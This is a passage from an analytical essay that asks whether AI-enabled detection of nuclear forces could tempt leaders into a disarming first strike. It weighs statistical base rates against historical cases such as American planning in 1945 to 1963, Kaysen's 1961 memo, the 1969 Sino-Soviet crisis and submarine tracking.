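Reiter's figure has a similar problem because it gives the share of wars that were preemptive, while a prediction about AI needs the share of tempting situations in which leaders struck. If leaders expected an imminent attack and saw a large advantage in striking first on 300 occasions, three preemptive wars would mean they struck 1% of the time. With only five such occasions, they would have struck 60% of the time. Betts thinks that preemption makes sense only when a government has reliable evidence of a coming attack and can reduce the damage by striking first, and that both conditions are seldom met. Preemption could therefore be rare because leaders resist the temptation or because they seldom face it.

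Statisticians call this the *reference-class problem*. Any event belongs to many groups, and its apparent probability depends on which group one chooses. A disarming strike made possible by AI could belong to any of these:

| Group | Record |
|---|---|
| Wars between states, 1816–1980 | 3 of 67 were preemptive |
| Major wars, 1816–1997 | 15 to 26 of 79 were preemptive or preventive |
| Years since a second state tested a nuclear weapon in 1949 | No first strikes on a nuclear-armed rival in 77 years |
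| Leaders who believed a disarming strike was almost certain to work | No strikes, and perhaps no such leaders |

The bottom row is closest to the case in dispute but has the least evidence.

Even if each of the 77 years were a separate trial with the same risk, the record would rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual risks above 3.8%. A risk of 3.8% a year would mean a 69% chance of a strike within 30 years.

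But the years are not equal or independent trials. Most of the danger falls in a few crises. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union "between one in three and even", as Stigler (2016) recounts in *The Danger of False Peril*. If he was even roughly right, those two weeks carried more risk than many quieter years combined. The conditions that kept the peace also carried over from one year to the next. If neither side could find the other's submarines in 1975, peace in 1976 is very weak evidence of what either would have done had it found them.

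### What a run of refusals can rule out

Counting opportunities to strike avoids some of these problems. Suppose that a leader with a real opportunity takes it with probability q, and that each decision is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no strikes in n opportunities is then (1 − q)^n. At 95% confidence, the record rules out only those values of q that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is

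q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of ten opportunities for a preemptive strike led to one, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. With only three opportunities, it could be as high as about 63%. Bringing that upper limit below 5% would take 59 opportunities without a strike, far more than anyone claims to have found.

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero. Someone who starts with no idea of q can get a middle estimate from a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which puts the chance of a strike at the next opportunity at 1/(n + 2) after n refusals. That is 8% after ten refusals and 20% after three. With no past opportunities it is 50%, which reflects only the initial ignorance. If no leader has ever believed that a disarming strike was nearly certain to succeed, there are no trials of that kind, and any confidence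 about how leaders would behave must come from other evidence, such as evidence about their reasons.

Repeated decisions by the same person also aren't independent. If three presidents made the ten refusals, and each would have given the same answer every time, there are only three observations, and the limit goes back up to 63%.

Refusals at lower odds are still worth something. Under the earlier rule, a leader motivated by fear strikes if (1 − p)L + C < rL. A leader who follows the rule and holds back must therefore have a C, the downside of even a successful strike, of at least

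(p + r − 1)L

Suppose L is 100 and r, the chance that the enemy will attack, is 0.3. If p, the chance of total success, is 0.5, the expression gives a minimum of −20 for C. C cannot be negative anyway, so we learn nothing about the leader's scruples from the refusal. If p is 0.9, a refusal implies that C is at least 20, and if p is 0.99, at least 29.

So a refusal is informative only if p and r add up to more than 1. If Kennedy's estimate of the chance of war is a fair guide to r in 1962, his restraint would be evidence of his scruples only if he also thought a disarming strike had more than a 50% chance of working, with r at the high end of his range, or more than 67%, with r at the low end. How many nuclear crises meet this condition depends on what leaders were told and believed at the time.

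### The opportunities that never arose

The crises in the record are a biased sample of possible crises. If Reiter is right that leaders use diplomacy to escape situations in which they might preempt, the most tempting situations are missing. Kroenig and Trager's finding that states with an unstable nuclear balance had fewer disputes is consistent with this. The record would then be useful evidence that leaders are good at avoiding such situations, but weaker evidence of what they do when they cannot. If a state suddenly discovered that a rival's submarines had become visible, leaders might have little time to avoid such a situation, especially in the middle of a crisis.

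Rivals also work hard to prevent opportunities for preemption. The superpowers spent enormous sums on silos, submarines and mobile launchers because they feared a first strike, so the lack of attacks on those forces is poor evidence that they did not need protection.

Secrecy distorts the record in another way. Van Evera argues that when striking first gives an advantage, states conceal their capabilities, and their rivals then misjudge how a war is likely to go. Lindley and Schildkraut found in *Is War Rational?* that the side that started a war won 73% of the time in the 1800s but only 33% of the time after 1945. Either the later attackers were willing to fight at poor odds or, as Lindley believes, many of them misjudged their chances. Leaders act on the odds as they see them, so even if there has never been a truly reliable disarming strike, a future leader could wrongly believe in one.

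The count may also be biased because an all-out nuclear war might have left few historians. Anyone able to study the question will therefore tend to find no such war in the record. This bias matters less for a disarming strike, since a successful one would have left plenty of witnesses.

### The best defence of the record

The record's variety is a strength that the calculations do not capture. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. Their leaders have included elected politicians, generals and revolutionaries, and some faced rivals they hated. If restraint had depended on one president's conscience or one country's political system, it would probably have failed somewhere. But most of these cases involved fear of retaliation, so variety alone cannot show that anything else contributed to restraint.

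Most of Reiter's 67 wars are more helpful on this point, because they involved no nuclear weapons. Leaders in those wars could expect to survive a failed attack, but preemption was still rare. Something other than fear of nuclear retaliation must have restrained them, perhaps diplomacy, political consequences or doubt about the enemy's intentions. Some of those restraints should still operate if AI exposes nuclear forces. The conventional cases, however, cannot show whether they would be strong enough when a successful strike would remove the enemy's ability to destroy the attacker's cities, a far greater reward than conventional preemption offered.

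History also gives reason to distrust alarming forecasts. Gavin (2020) points out in *How Dangerous?* that as early as 1947 people thought a nuclear third world war was almost inevitable. Later experts predicted that dozens of less responsible states would get the bomb, and some thought a terrorist nuclear explosion in the United States was nearly certain. None of this happened. Mao's China seemed as hard to deter as any state since, yet the United States learned to live with its nuclear weapons. China built few of them and soon became a de facto ally.

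Forecasters who were nearly certain of war were wrong, which is a reason for caution about treating an attack as inevitable now. But the record is much weaker evidence against an estimate that the risk of a first strike was 1% a year, because at that rate there was a 46% chance of 77 years without one. The old forecasts also failed while the major arsenals were mostly hidden. Gavin does not claim to know why there has been no thermonuclear war, and says declassified documents show that Cold War crises were often far more dangerous than people had thought.

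This history can also give leaders a reason to wait even if a strike is sure to work, because the threat may go away by itself. Betts recalls that some American officials wanted a preventive war against Stalin in the early 1950s, and within a few years Stalin was dead. Others wanted to destroy China's nuclear facilities in the 1960s, and by the early 1970s Mao was a tacit ally against the Soviet Union. These cases will carry less weight with a leader who believes a rival is about to gain a permanent lead in AI.

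## What American leaders were told a first strike would achieve, 1945 to 1963

A leader's refusal to strike first is good evidence of moral restraint only if the leader thought the strike would work. The American archives are the best place to look for such refusals, because the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons from 1945 until the early 1960s, and historians can now read much of what advisers told three presidents about using them.

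### When only one side had the bomb

Until the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon on 29 August 1949, American planners did not have to fear nuclear retaliation, but they worried that an atomic attack would not win a war.

According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000), a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, found that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry. The study also found that the attack would do little to weaken the public's will to fight and might even strengthen it. The main benefit would be that nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

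The Joint Chiefs built this finding into Offtackle, the war plan they approved in December 1949. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, they expected that the bombing would not stop the Soviet offensive and that the Western allies would be too weak to hold Western Europe. The allies would try to hold Britain and North Africa, keep bombing, and later invade the continent much as they had in 1944. Soviet planners seem to have expected the same kind of war. So even without nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union could have punished an American attack by occupying the countries the United States most wanted to protect.

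*NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of strategy from April 1950, set out the arguments against preventive war. The Soviet arsenal was still tiny. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb until the last days of 1949. But *NSC 68* expressed doubt that atomic bombing alone would make the Kremlin surrender, and said Soviet forces could still take most or all of Europe and Asia.

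"Apart from this", NSC 68 said, a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans", and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Even more people abroad, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a stable peace afterwards. NSC 68 evidently treated the moral objection as a separate reason for restraint, although part of it concerned practical consequences. It ruled out preventive attack but left room for preemption when an enemy blow was "on its way or about to be delivered".

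### Was it conscience or weakness?

According to the report for the Office of Net Assessment, moral aversion to starting a war was probably the main reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. The report finds the usual practical explanations incomplete. The country had few warheads ready in 1946 and 1947, but President Truman could have put more resources into making them. Western armies were weak because governments had demobilised them so fast. Japan had surrendered after two atomic bombs, so officials had some reason to think bombing could force a surrender.

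These are good reasons to doubt that military weakness was the whole explanation. A government eager to use its monopoly would probably have built more bombs. But we cannot tell from this what Truman would have done with an attack he expected to succeed, because his planners never offered him one. American officials also expected the monopoly to last several years longer than it did, so they felt little pressure to act before it ended.

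Historians disagree about how seriously the government considered preventive war. The Office of Net Assessment report finds no serious American contemplation of it during the nuclear monopoly, but Gentile found more interest. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll concluded that the United States must be prepared to attack before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider such a change in policy. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs in the report they sent him so that he would read them carefully.

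Some officials went further in public. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, spoke of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, lost his post that year after recommending a preventive war in an interview. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum that reviews work on international history, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars think.

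Truman rejected preventive war. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. Gentile warns that Truman was projecting later ideas about deterrence onto these years, when military planning was mostly about winning a war. Still, Truman had heard the argument and did not adopt it.

Truman's restraint during the American nuclear monopoly does not show that conscience alone would restrain a government, because an attack would also have meant a long war and the probable loss of Western Europe. Those dangers might deter a government less if it had just destroyed its rival's nuclear forces and still had hundreds of warheads to threaten the rival's army.

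### The 1950s

The Korean War gave American presidents another reason to think about using nuclear weapons against an enemy that had none. Holloway reports that officials studied the idea several times and kept finding difficulties. Korea had few good targets, and bombing China could widen the war. European allies strongly opposed using the bomb, and using it against Asians a second time might have damaged the American position in Asia.

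President Eisenhower was more willing than Truman to consider a first strike. In March 1953 he said that he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo surrounding atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". His remark shows that a president could feel constrained by the taboo without sharing it. A taboo that a leader doesn't share can still restrain a government, but it depends on the opinion of allies and voters, which the leader may hope to change.

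Hydrogen bombs then made Eisenhower more cautious. At a summit in Geneva in 1955, he told Soviet leaders that a country using modern weapons "genuinely risked destroying itself". He added that the prevailing winds would make a major war fatal to the whole Northern Hemisphere. If so, even an attacker that escaped retaliation might suffer terribly from its own fallout. If Lieber and Press are right, more accurate weapons could remove much of that danger today.

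Eisenhower also received regular estimates of the damage a war would do from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small and very secret group under the National Security Council. The historian William Burr describes its surviving reports in the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear War* (2014). The 1957 report covered several hypothetical Soviet attacks in 1960. One killed 85 million Americans, while another killed fewer, 46 million, because American air defences were on alert. The 1958 report projected that 50 million Americans would die and that the American response would kill 196 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies within a month.

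Eisenhower thought this response was about as destructive as it should be, because there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure. So he had moral limits, but they allowed for killing a fifth of the communist bloc's population in retaliation.

The 1950s studies that Burr describes all began with a Soviet attack, so Eisenhower could not learn from them what an American first strike would achieve. In the 1957 study, American bombers left the Soviet Union with "no remaining capability to deliver a nuclear attack", but by then the Soviet Union had already devastated the United States.

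The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a Pentagon research body, examined what a first strike could achieve in a report of December 1960, WSEG-50. Its analysts briefed Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, on 26 January 1961, six days after John F. Kennedy became president. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, they did not regard counterforce (attacking the enemy's nuclear forces) alone as "a high confidence measure" for preventing unacceptable damage, even if the United States struck first. They expected each superpower to be able to keep a force that the other could not neutralise "without a major technological breakthrough".

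The analysts therefore advised the government to build forces that could clearly retaliate, and to meet local attacks with local forces. They were planning for the mid-1960s, when they expected long-range missiles to be the most effective strategic weapons. Their conclusion supports the claim that the best available advice was against relying on a first strike. But they explicitly made an exception for a technological breakthrough, which some people now expect from AI.

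### The briefing of July 1961

In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers until December to agree to a peace treaty that would change the status of West Berlin. Soviet forces nearby could have overwhelmed the small Western garrison there in days. If fighting began and went badly, the existing American plan was an all-out nuclear attack.

On 20 July, as the crisis grew, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee gave Kennedy his first briefing. Historians have disagreed about whether he heard a study of a Soviet attack or a plan for an American one.

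The dispute began in 1994, when The American Prospect published notes that Colonel Howard Burris, the vice president's military aide, took at the meeting. Burris recorded that General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the study assumed "a surprise attack in late 1963, preceded by a period of heightened tensions". Kennedy asked whether anyone had assessed the damage a preemptive attack would do to the Soviet Union. He also asked about an attack in the winter of 1962. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, replied that it would be much less effective because there would be considerably fewer missiles.

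The article took these to be American missiles and concluded that the military had shown Kennedy a plan to strike first when the American lead in missiles would be greatest. Kennedy's question about how long people would have to stay in shelters seemed to fit this reading, since fallout from an attack on the Soviet Union could drift to the United States.

Burr rejects this reading, and the subcommittee's summary supports him. It describes "the surprise Soviet attack" and its effects on the United States, including the deaths of between 48 and 71 million people. Kennedy also asked whether anyone had studied an American attack, which he would have had little reason to do if he had just heard such a study. Censors have removed parts of the summary, but if those parts describe an American first-strike plan, it would have to have been a second subject of the briefing.

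The article was right that Kennedy was asking about an American first strike. Lemnitzer promised to answer him in private, and Burris's notes do not include the answer. Kennedy told Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race," probably after this briefing.

### Kaysen's plan for a small surprise attack

That summer American officials were also learning that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than they had feared. Much of the evidence came from new satellite pictures. By September, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The American Prospect article cites an estimate from later in 1961 that just four missiles were in place, all at one site. The United States had 79 ICBMs in its war plan, along with 80 missiles on submarines and more than 1,200 long-range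 bombers.

Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, thought the weakness of the Soviet force might make a different kind of attack possible. He described it in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, a memorandum of 5 September 1961 to General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative.

Kaysen began with the existing plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for 1962 (SIOP-62). He objected to the number of people it would kill and thought it would fail to protect the United States. So many aircraft would be in the air that Soviet radar would almost certainly detect them, and the Soviet Union would then launch some of its weapons. The planners themselves expected at least 16 million American casualties. Kaysen doubted that the president would be ready to order such an attack if Soviet forces beat back three divisions in Germany.

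Kaysen suggested attacking only the weapons that could reach the United States, with so few bombers that they might arrive unnoticed. He counted 46 home bases for Soviet bombers, 26 northern bases they would use on the way to America, and at most eight ICBM sites with two aim points each. Of these 88 aim points, the 26 northern bases could be attacked an hour later, which left 62 for the first wave. This would take 41 bombers, with 21 hitting two aim points each and 20 hitting one each. Kaysen added 14 more in case a quarter of the bombers failed to arrive.

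| | SIOP-62, full force | Kaysen's first wave |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and missiles | 2,258 | 55 bombers |
| Aim points | 1,077 | 62, and 26 more an hour later |
| Expected Soviet deaths | 54% of the population | Probably 500,000 to 1 million |

The bombers would cross the Soviet border at many points, flying low to avoid radar, and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. The United States would hold most of its weapons in reserve. It would then tell Khrushchev that it was attacking only military targets and would spare his cities if he spared American ones.

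Kaysen wrote that the raid had "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success", but he was unsure how many missile sites there were. He warned that Soviet bombers might move to other bases or already be in the air with bombs on board, and that Soviet submarines might be at sea. Some enemy weapons could escape "regardless of the skill with which the raid were executed". Soviet radar might also detect the incoming raid in time for most of the Soviet force to launch.

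He then estimated the damage that surviving Soviet weapons could do. The whole Soviet force could probably deliver 1,000 to 2,000 megatons, so a raid that destroyed 90% of it would leave 100 to 200 megatons. Even a few megatons on American cities would kill 5 to 13 million people, because so many lived in New York and Chicago.

The plan also left Western Europe exposed. It postponed attacks on another 25 aim points, which covered Soviet missiles that could reach European cities. Kaysen suggested that a threat against Soviet cities might be enough to stop the Soviet Union from firing those missiles. He wrote of the plan as a whole that whether such threats would work "remains a matter of speculation".

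### How likely was it to work?

Kaysen gave no figure for the chance of destroying every target. As a rough comparison, the SIOP-62 planners estimated an average 87% chance that at least one weapon would explode on each aim point, and they often sent several weapons to the same place. At that rate, about 11 of Kaysen's 88 aim points would escape. Bombers that achieved surprise might do better, and Kaysen thought the official figures could be wrong in either direction. But even if each aim point had a 99% chance of being hit, and failures were independent, the chance of hitting all 88 would be only 41%.

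Timing was another weakness. Kennedy asked his advisers how quickly the Soviet Union could fire its missiles. Lemnitzer reported on 27 September that crews on routine standby, with cold equipment and empty fuel tanks, might need up to three hours, while crews on alert with fuelled missiles would need only five to ten minutes (Burr 2001, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*).

A raid lasting 15 minutes could therefore catch missiles on routine standby but might fail against missiles on alert. But Kaysen intended the raid for a time when Soviet and American troops were already fighting in Germany and the Americans were losing. Soviet commanders would have had good reason to put their missiles on alert by then, so the plan would have been most likely to succeed in a quiet period, when Kennedy had the least reason to use it.

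In 1986 Kaysen told the makers of WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the plan was "a back of the envelope calculation" and that "we weren't very confident". He and Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official who worked on it with him, had wanted to see what such an attack would look like, but they did not think carrying it out was a good idea.

Most military planners were more pessimistic about a first strike. Kaysen reported that they expected the Soviet Union to launch some weapons whatever happened, because the United States would never achieve both surprise and the complete destruction of the Soviet force. He thought their plan made surprise harder to achieve, since an attack as large as SIOP-62 could hardly go unnoticed.

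### How officials reacted

Kaysen's colleagues Theodore Sorensen and Marcus Raskin criticised him for proposing the plan at all. Kaysen accepted that making a plan can be the first step toward using it. But he argued that having no small plan could also be dangerous, because a president who felt he had to act would have only the enormous one.

On 19 September, Taylor gave Kennedy a summary of the memorandum and sent Lemnitzer a list of questions that, in Burr's view, clearly reflected the concerns of Kennedy and McNamara. Taylor asked whether a limited first strike was feasible and whether an attack could spare cities, Eastern Europe and China. Under SIOP-62, the United States would bomb China even if it had stayed out of the war.

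The next day Kennedy met General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers. Power did not believe the new estimate of about 20 Soviet launch pads, and he thought the Soviet Union might attack by surprise. He said that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the main Soviet nuclear targets. Kennedy did not comment on this advice.

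Power, the general most willing to strike first, was therefore also the one who trusted the intelligence least. If he was right that there were more missiles than anyone had found, an attack on the known sites would have been more likely to fail. A leader with an AI report that every enemy launcher had been located might get the same combination of advice to strike and doubt about the intelligence.

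Kaysen also raised a danger unrelated to his own plan. If a false alarm sent American bombers toward the Soviet Union and the president called them back, they would need about eight hours after landing before they could take off again, and the country would be weaker in the meantime. Officials might therefore refuse to believe that the alarm was false, so even the much stronger side could feel something like the pressure to use its weapons before losing them.

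Lemnitzer replied to the questions on 11 October, defending SIOP-62 as far better than any earlier plan. He argued that more flexibility would have to wait because American forces that might not survive an attack had to be ready for quick use. He did not object to striking first, since American plans already included an option to do so on warning of a Soviet attack. But Burr reads the reply as tacitly rejecting a limited first strike, so Kennedy still had only the massive one.

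On 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline. Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave a speech that Kennedy had approved. Gilpatric hinted that the United States knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had, and said American power to retaliate was so great that a Soviet attack would be suicidal. Kennedy's government had discovered that the Soviet Union was much weaker than it had seemed, and used the discovery to strengthen its own bargaining position.

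### What held Kennedy back

The events of 1961 are weaker evidence of moral restraint than they may appear, because Kennedy did not turn down an attack that he thought would work. He received a rough outline of an attack to be used after a defeat in Germany, and no such defeat occurred. The surviving record of his meeting with Power is brief and does not mention Kaysen's alternative.

Kennedy's questions suggest that he cared about both Soviet retaliation and the people an American attack would kill. He asked how fast the Soviets could launch their missiles, which mattered mainly because the missiles might hit the United States. He also asked whether an attack could spare cities and countries that were not fighting. Kaysen remembered that Kennedy instinctively looked for the smallest effective response.

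Rusk later recalled that Kennedy was appalled by nuclear war and sometimes brooded over whether he would have to start one. Sorensen wrote that the July briefing had confirmed that a first strike was no longer an option for either side, because even a surprise missile attack would bring devastating retaliation. Sorensen exaggerated the strength of the Soviet missile force in 1961, as The American Prospect article points out. But the Soviet Union also had bombers, and by Kaysen's figures a few surviving weapons would have been enough to kill millions of Americans.

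Fear of retaliation was therefore enough to restrain Kennedy, whether or not his moral objections would have been enough on their own. No known estimate from 1961 gave him even a 50% chance of destroying every Soviet weapon that could reach the United States. Unless his advisers became much more optimistic over the following year, his restraint in the Cuban missile crisis is weak evidence of what he would have done if a first strike had been almost certain to succeed.

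### From advantage to stalemate

The Net Evaluation Subcommittee studied American first strikes in its next two reports. In 1962 it imagined a war in 1965 that began with a North Vietnamese invasion of South Vietnam and Laos and drew in China and the Soviet Union. In one version the Soviet Union preempted, and in the other the United States did. Both versions progressed from attacks on nuclear forces to massive attacks on cities, and millions of people died on each side. The subcommittee still found that the "net balance" would favour the United States.

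This meant only that the United States would end the war in a better position than its enemies, which falls far short of disarming them with a strike. Kaysen had criticised such reasoning the year before, writing that by that standard the United States would "somehow or other" have won if it lost 30% of its people while the communist bloc lost 60%.

In 1963 the subcommittee studied several possible wars between 1964 and 1968. It concluded that neither country could avoid "very severe damage and high casualties" in a full nuclear exchange, even if the United States struck first. The American Prospect article suggested that an American first strike might have succeeded in late 1963, but the subcommittee expected any such opportunity to be gone by 1964.

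Kennedy discussed the findings with the National Security Council on 12 September 1963. He concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that preemption no longer offered an advantage. General Leon Johnson, who directed the subcommittee, thought this made nuclear war impossible as long as rational people were in charge. Rusk was less sure, and said that if each side believed the other would never use nuclear weapons, one of them might be tempted to push the other too far. American planners kept the option of striking first if they had warning of a Soviet attack.

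## What happened when hidden forces became easier to find

The nuclear stalemate that Kennedy recognised in 1963 existed only between the two superpowers. In 1969 the Soviet Union came close to war with China, a nuclear state that could barely have hit back. In the same period the United States was learning to find Soviet submarines, and it later began hunting mobile launchers. Nobody launched a first strike in any of these cases, but both sides reacted in ways that a count of strikes leaves out.

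### The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969

On the night of 1 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers hid on Zhenbao, a disputed island in a river on the Soviet border. The next morning they ambushed a Soviet patrol. Michael Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, a study for the US Defense Department, argues that Mao meant the attack to deter Soviet aggression, since Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before. Soviet leaders saw the attack only as aggression. They probably started the larger battle on 15 March, and then tried to frighten China into border talks.

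The Soviet Union boasted of its nuclear rockets in Mandarin radio broadcasts and said China had nothing to match them. In June, Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed those sites. The Soviet government publicly denied that it was planning such an attack.

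China's leaders did not take the early threats seriously. In April the premier, Zhou Enlai, called Soviet behaviour an empty show of strength. Two events in August changed their minds. Soviet troops killed dozens of Chinese soldiers in an ambush far to the west, and Richard Helms, the CIA director, told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear programme.

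In 1969, China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers. Mao had said the previous November that his country was "in a sense" still a non-nuclear power. Most Soviet military specialists thought the Chinese arsenal could not survive a first strike and retaliate. This is the closest known case to the one in dispute, where a government can attack a nuclear rival with little fear of nuclear retaliation.

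Historians disagree about how close the Soviet Union came to attacking China. Lyle Goldstein's *Preventive Attack and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) argues, according to a review by Mark Moyar, that Soviet leaders seriously considered military strikes and held back only because they feared a long ground war. Gerson finds no evidence that they seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, and thinks Soviet hints of one were meant to force China to negotiate. But he cites a Soviet defector's claim that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use huge nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat for good. Another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, reportedly objected that this would mean a world war.

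The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Goldstein's argument covers both conventional and nuclear strikes. Gerson accepts that Moscow may have given more thought to a conventional air attack. The CIA considered such an attack the most attractive Soviet military option, but still risky.

In both accounts, China's army was important in deterring an attack. Zhou told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport on 11 September that China would treat a strike on its nuclear bases as war and fight to the end. Millions of Chinese soldiers could have threatened Vladivostok and cut the Trans-Siberian Railway. American analysts also doubted that Moscow could be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, and noted that China could build more.

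In the earlier rule, p is the chance of destroying every weapon that could retaliate, and C is the downside of even a perfectly successful strike. In 1969, p may have been fairly high, but C was high too. C consisted largely of the land war that would have followed, and the objections Gerson reports were about that war rather than the morality of a strike. The case therefore shows that something other than nuclear retaliation can restrain a government, but it doesn't show that moral objections can.

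The Soviet case may also be a poor guide to a future crisis between the United States and China. The Chinese army could not invade California as it could have invaded Siberia. If China lost its nuclear weapons, it could still attack Taiwan or American bases in Asia, which might deter an American president, but that would be a smaller threat than the one Soviet leaders faced.

### How China reacted to the danger

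Chinese leaders became more frightened after they agreed to talk with the Soviets. They predicted a Soviet attack three times in less than six weeks. Before Kosygin's visit, they worried that his plane would be full of commandos. They then expected an attack on 1 October, China's national holiday. Lin Biao, the defence minister, moved aircraft away from Beijing, blocked runways and proposed emptying a reservoir in case the Soviets bombed its dam. When neither attack came, they took this as a sign that one was coming. They feared that the plane bringing Soviet negotiators later that month would carry nuclear weapons.

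Mao and Lin both left the capital. On 18 October, without first getting Mao's approval, Lin ordered the army to disperse its heavy weapons and the missile force to prepare for launch. This is the only time China is known to have put its nuclear forces on alert. One of Lin's aides warned that a single careless shot could start a world war. Lin insisted that Mao would have to approve any launch. Lin did not know exactly what was in the arsenal, and his order included a type of missile that was not yet in service.

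China did not fire, although its leaders thought an attack was imminent and knew their missiles were vulnerable. This is some evidence that an exposed state can resist use-it-or-lose-it pressure. But China had little to gain from firing first, since its few missiles could hardly have weakened the Soviet arsenal. An exposed state with hundreds of accurate missiles might be more tempted to fire first, in the hope of limiting the damage it was about to suffer.

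### Following Soviet submarines

The United States became very good at finding Soviet submarines. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the boats had to enter the Atlantic to threaten American cities. On the way they passed through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which were a good place for the US Navy to listen for them.

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) explains how the American navy searched for Soviet submarines. Sound slows down as seawater gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. It bends toward the depth where it travels slowest, so it can stay within one layer of the ocean and remain clear for hundreds of miles. The navy placed underwater microphones to listen to this layer. The microphones showed roughly where a submarine was, and aircraft and quiet American submarines then found it. An American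 boat sometimes followed a Soviet one for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American boats collided at least three times with the submarines they were following.

The Soviet navy responded in the 1970s with Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet Union. Soviet forces could protect the submarines in these areas, known as *bastions*, and sound did not travel as far in the shallow water. Later Soviet submarines were also much quieter. The Soviets knew about the danger partly through a spy ring inside the US Navy.

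The Americans adapted in turn by towing long lines of microphones behind ships, developing sensors they could place quickly near the bastions, and reportedly tapping Soviet naval cables on the seabed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice.

### Hunting mobile launchers

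In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile carried on a truck. That July, President Reagan's government ordered an urgent programme to make such targets vulnerable. According to a declassified history that Long and Green cite, the programme required the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the force. Its aim was damage limitation. An attack that met the standard could still leave 25 to 50% of the launchers intact, so it would have fallen far short of a disarming strike.

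Radio signals were one way to find the mobile launchers. Missile crews probably had to report their positions to headquarters from time to time. If a crew reported being at a code-named site that analysts had already located, the analysts could place the launcher without seeing it. They could also rule out roads that would not support a vehicle weighing more than 100 tons. The United States began developing a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but cancelled it after the Cold War ended.

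How well any of this worked is still partly secret. Long and Green show that the hidden forces were much easier to find than most outside experts believed, but they take no position on whether an American strike would have succeeded at any particular time. Some of their best evidence comes from officers describing their own side's achievements, and no war tested those claims.

Even if the navy could have sunk every Soviet missile submarine at sea, the Soviet Union would still have had a large force in silos, which it could launch within minutes during a crisis. American restraint in these years is therefore weak evidence of how a president would act if a disarming strike were reliable. It is also unclear whether civilian leaders knew enough about the navy's successes to have considered exploiting them and decided against it.

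The Soviet response is better evidence for expecting restraint. Moscow learned that one of its most important forces was vulnerable and spent years making it safer, without attacking anyone. The Soviet Union had plenty of time and spare weapons, while China in 1969 had neither. The contrast between their responses suggests that these advantages help an exposed state stay calm.

### Is China building because it feels exposed?

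China kept a small arsenal for decades after the 1969 crisis. In 2020 the US Defense Department estimated China's warhead count in the low 200s. In December 2025 the department put the count in the low 600s through 2024 and projected more than 1,000 by 2030, although it said production had slowed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' estimate of about 620 in July 2026 is consistent with that slowdown. China has also built the silos and early-warning system described earlier.

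Fear of American counterforce is one plausible explanation for China's nuclear growth. Long and Green warned in 2015, before most of this growth, that China would probably not accept decisive nuclear inferiority forever. China's investments in silos and early warning fit this explanation quite well, since both make sense for a government that is losing confidence in its ability to hide missile trucks and submarines. Chinese military researchers' worries about American AI also support it.

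Others attribute the growth of China's arsenal mainly to ambition. China may want a large arsenal for prestige, or to discourage the United States from defending Taiwan. The timing gives this view some support, because American tracking had been improving since the 1990s and China could have afforded more warheads long before 2020.

The two explanations are hard to separate because they predict similar purchases. A government that wanted to use force against Taiwan would also want its arsenal to survive an American attack. Fear probably explains the early-warning system better than prestige does, because few people see a warning satellite. It is less clear that fear alone explains why China would need 1,000 warheads.

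The growth of China's arsenal may also make a first strike less tempting. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, notes that a small arsenal can give a rival an incentive to attack, because the rival might hope to destroy all of it at once. Every extra missile that China can launch or hide makes that hope less realistic.

### What a count of strikes misses

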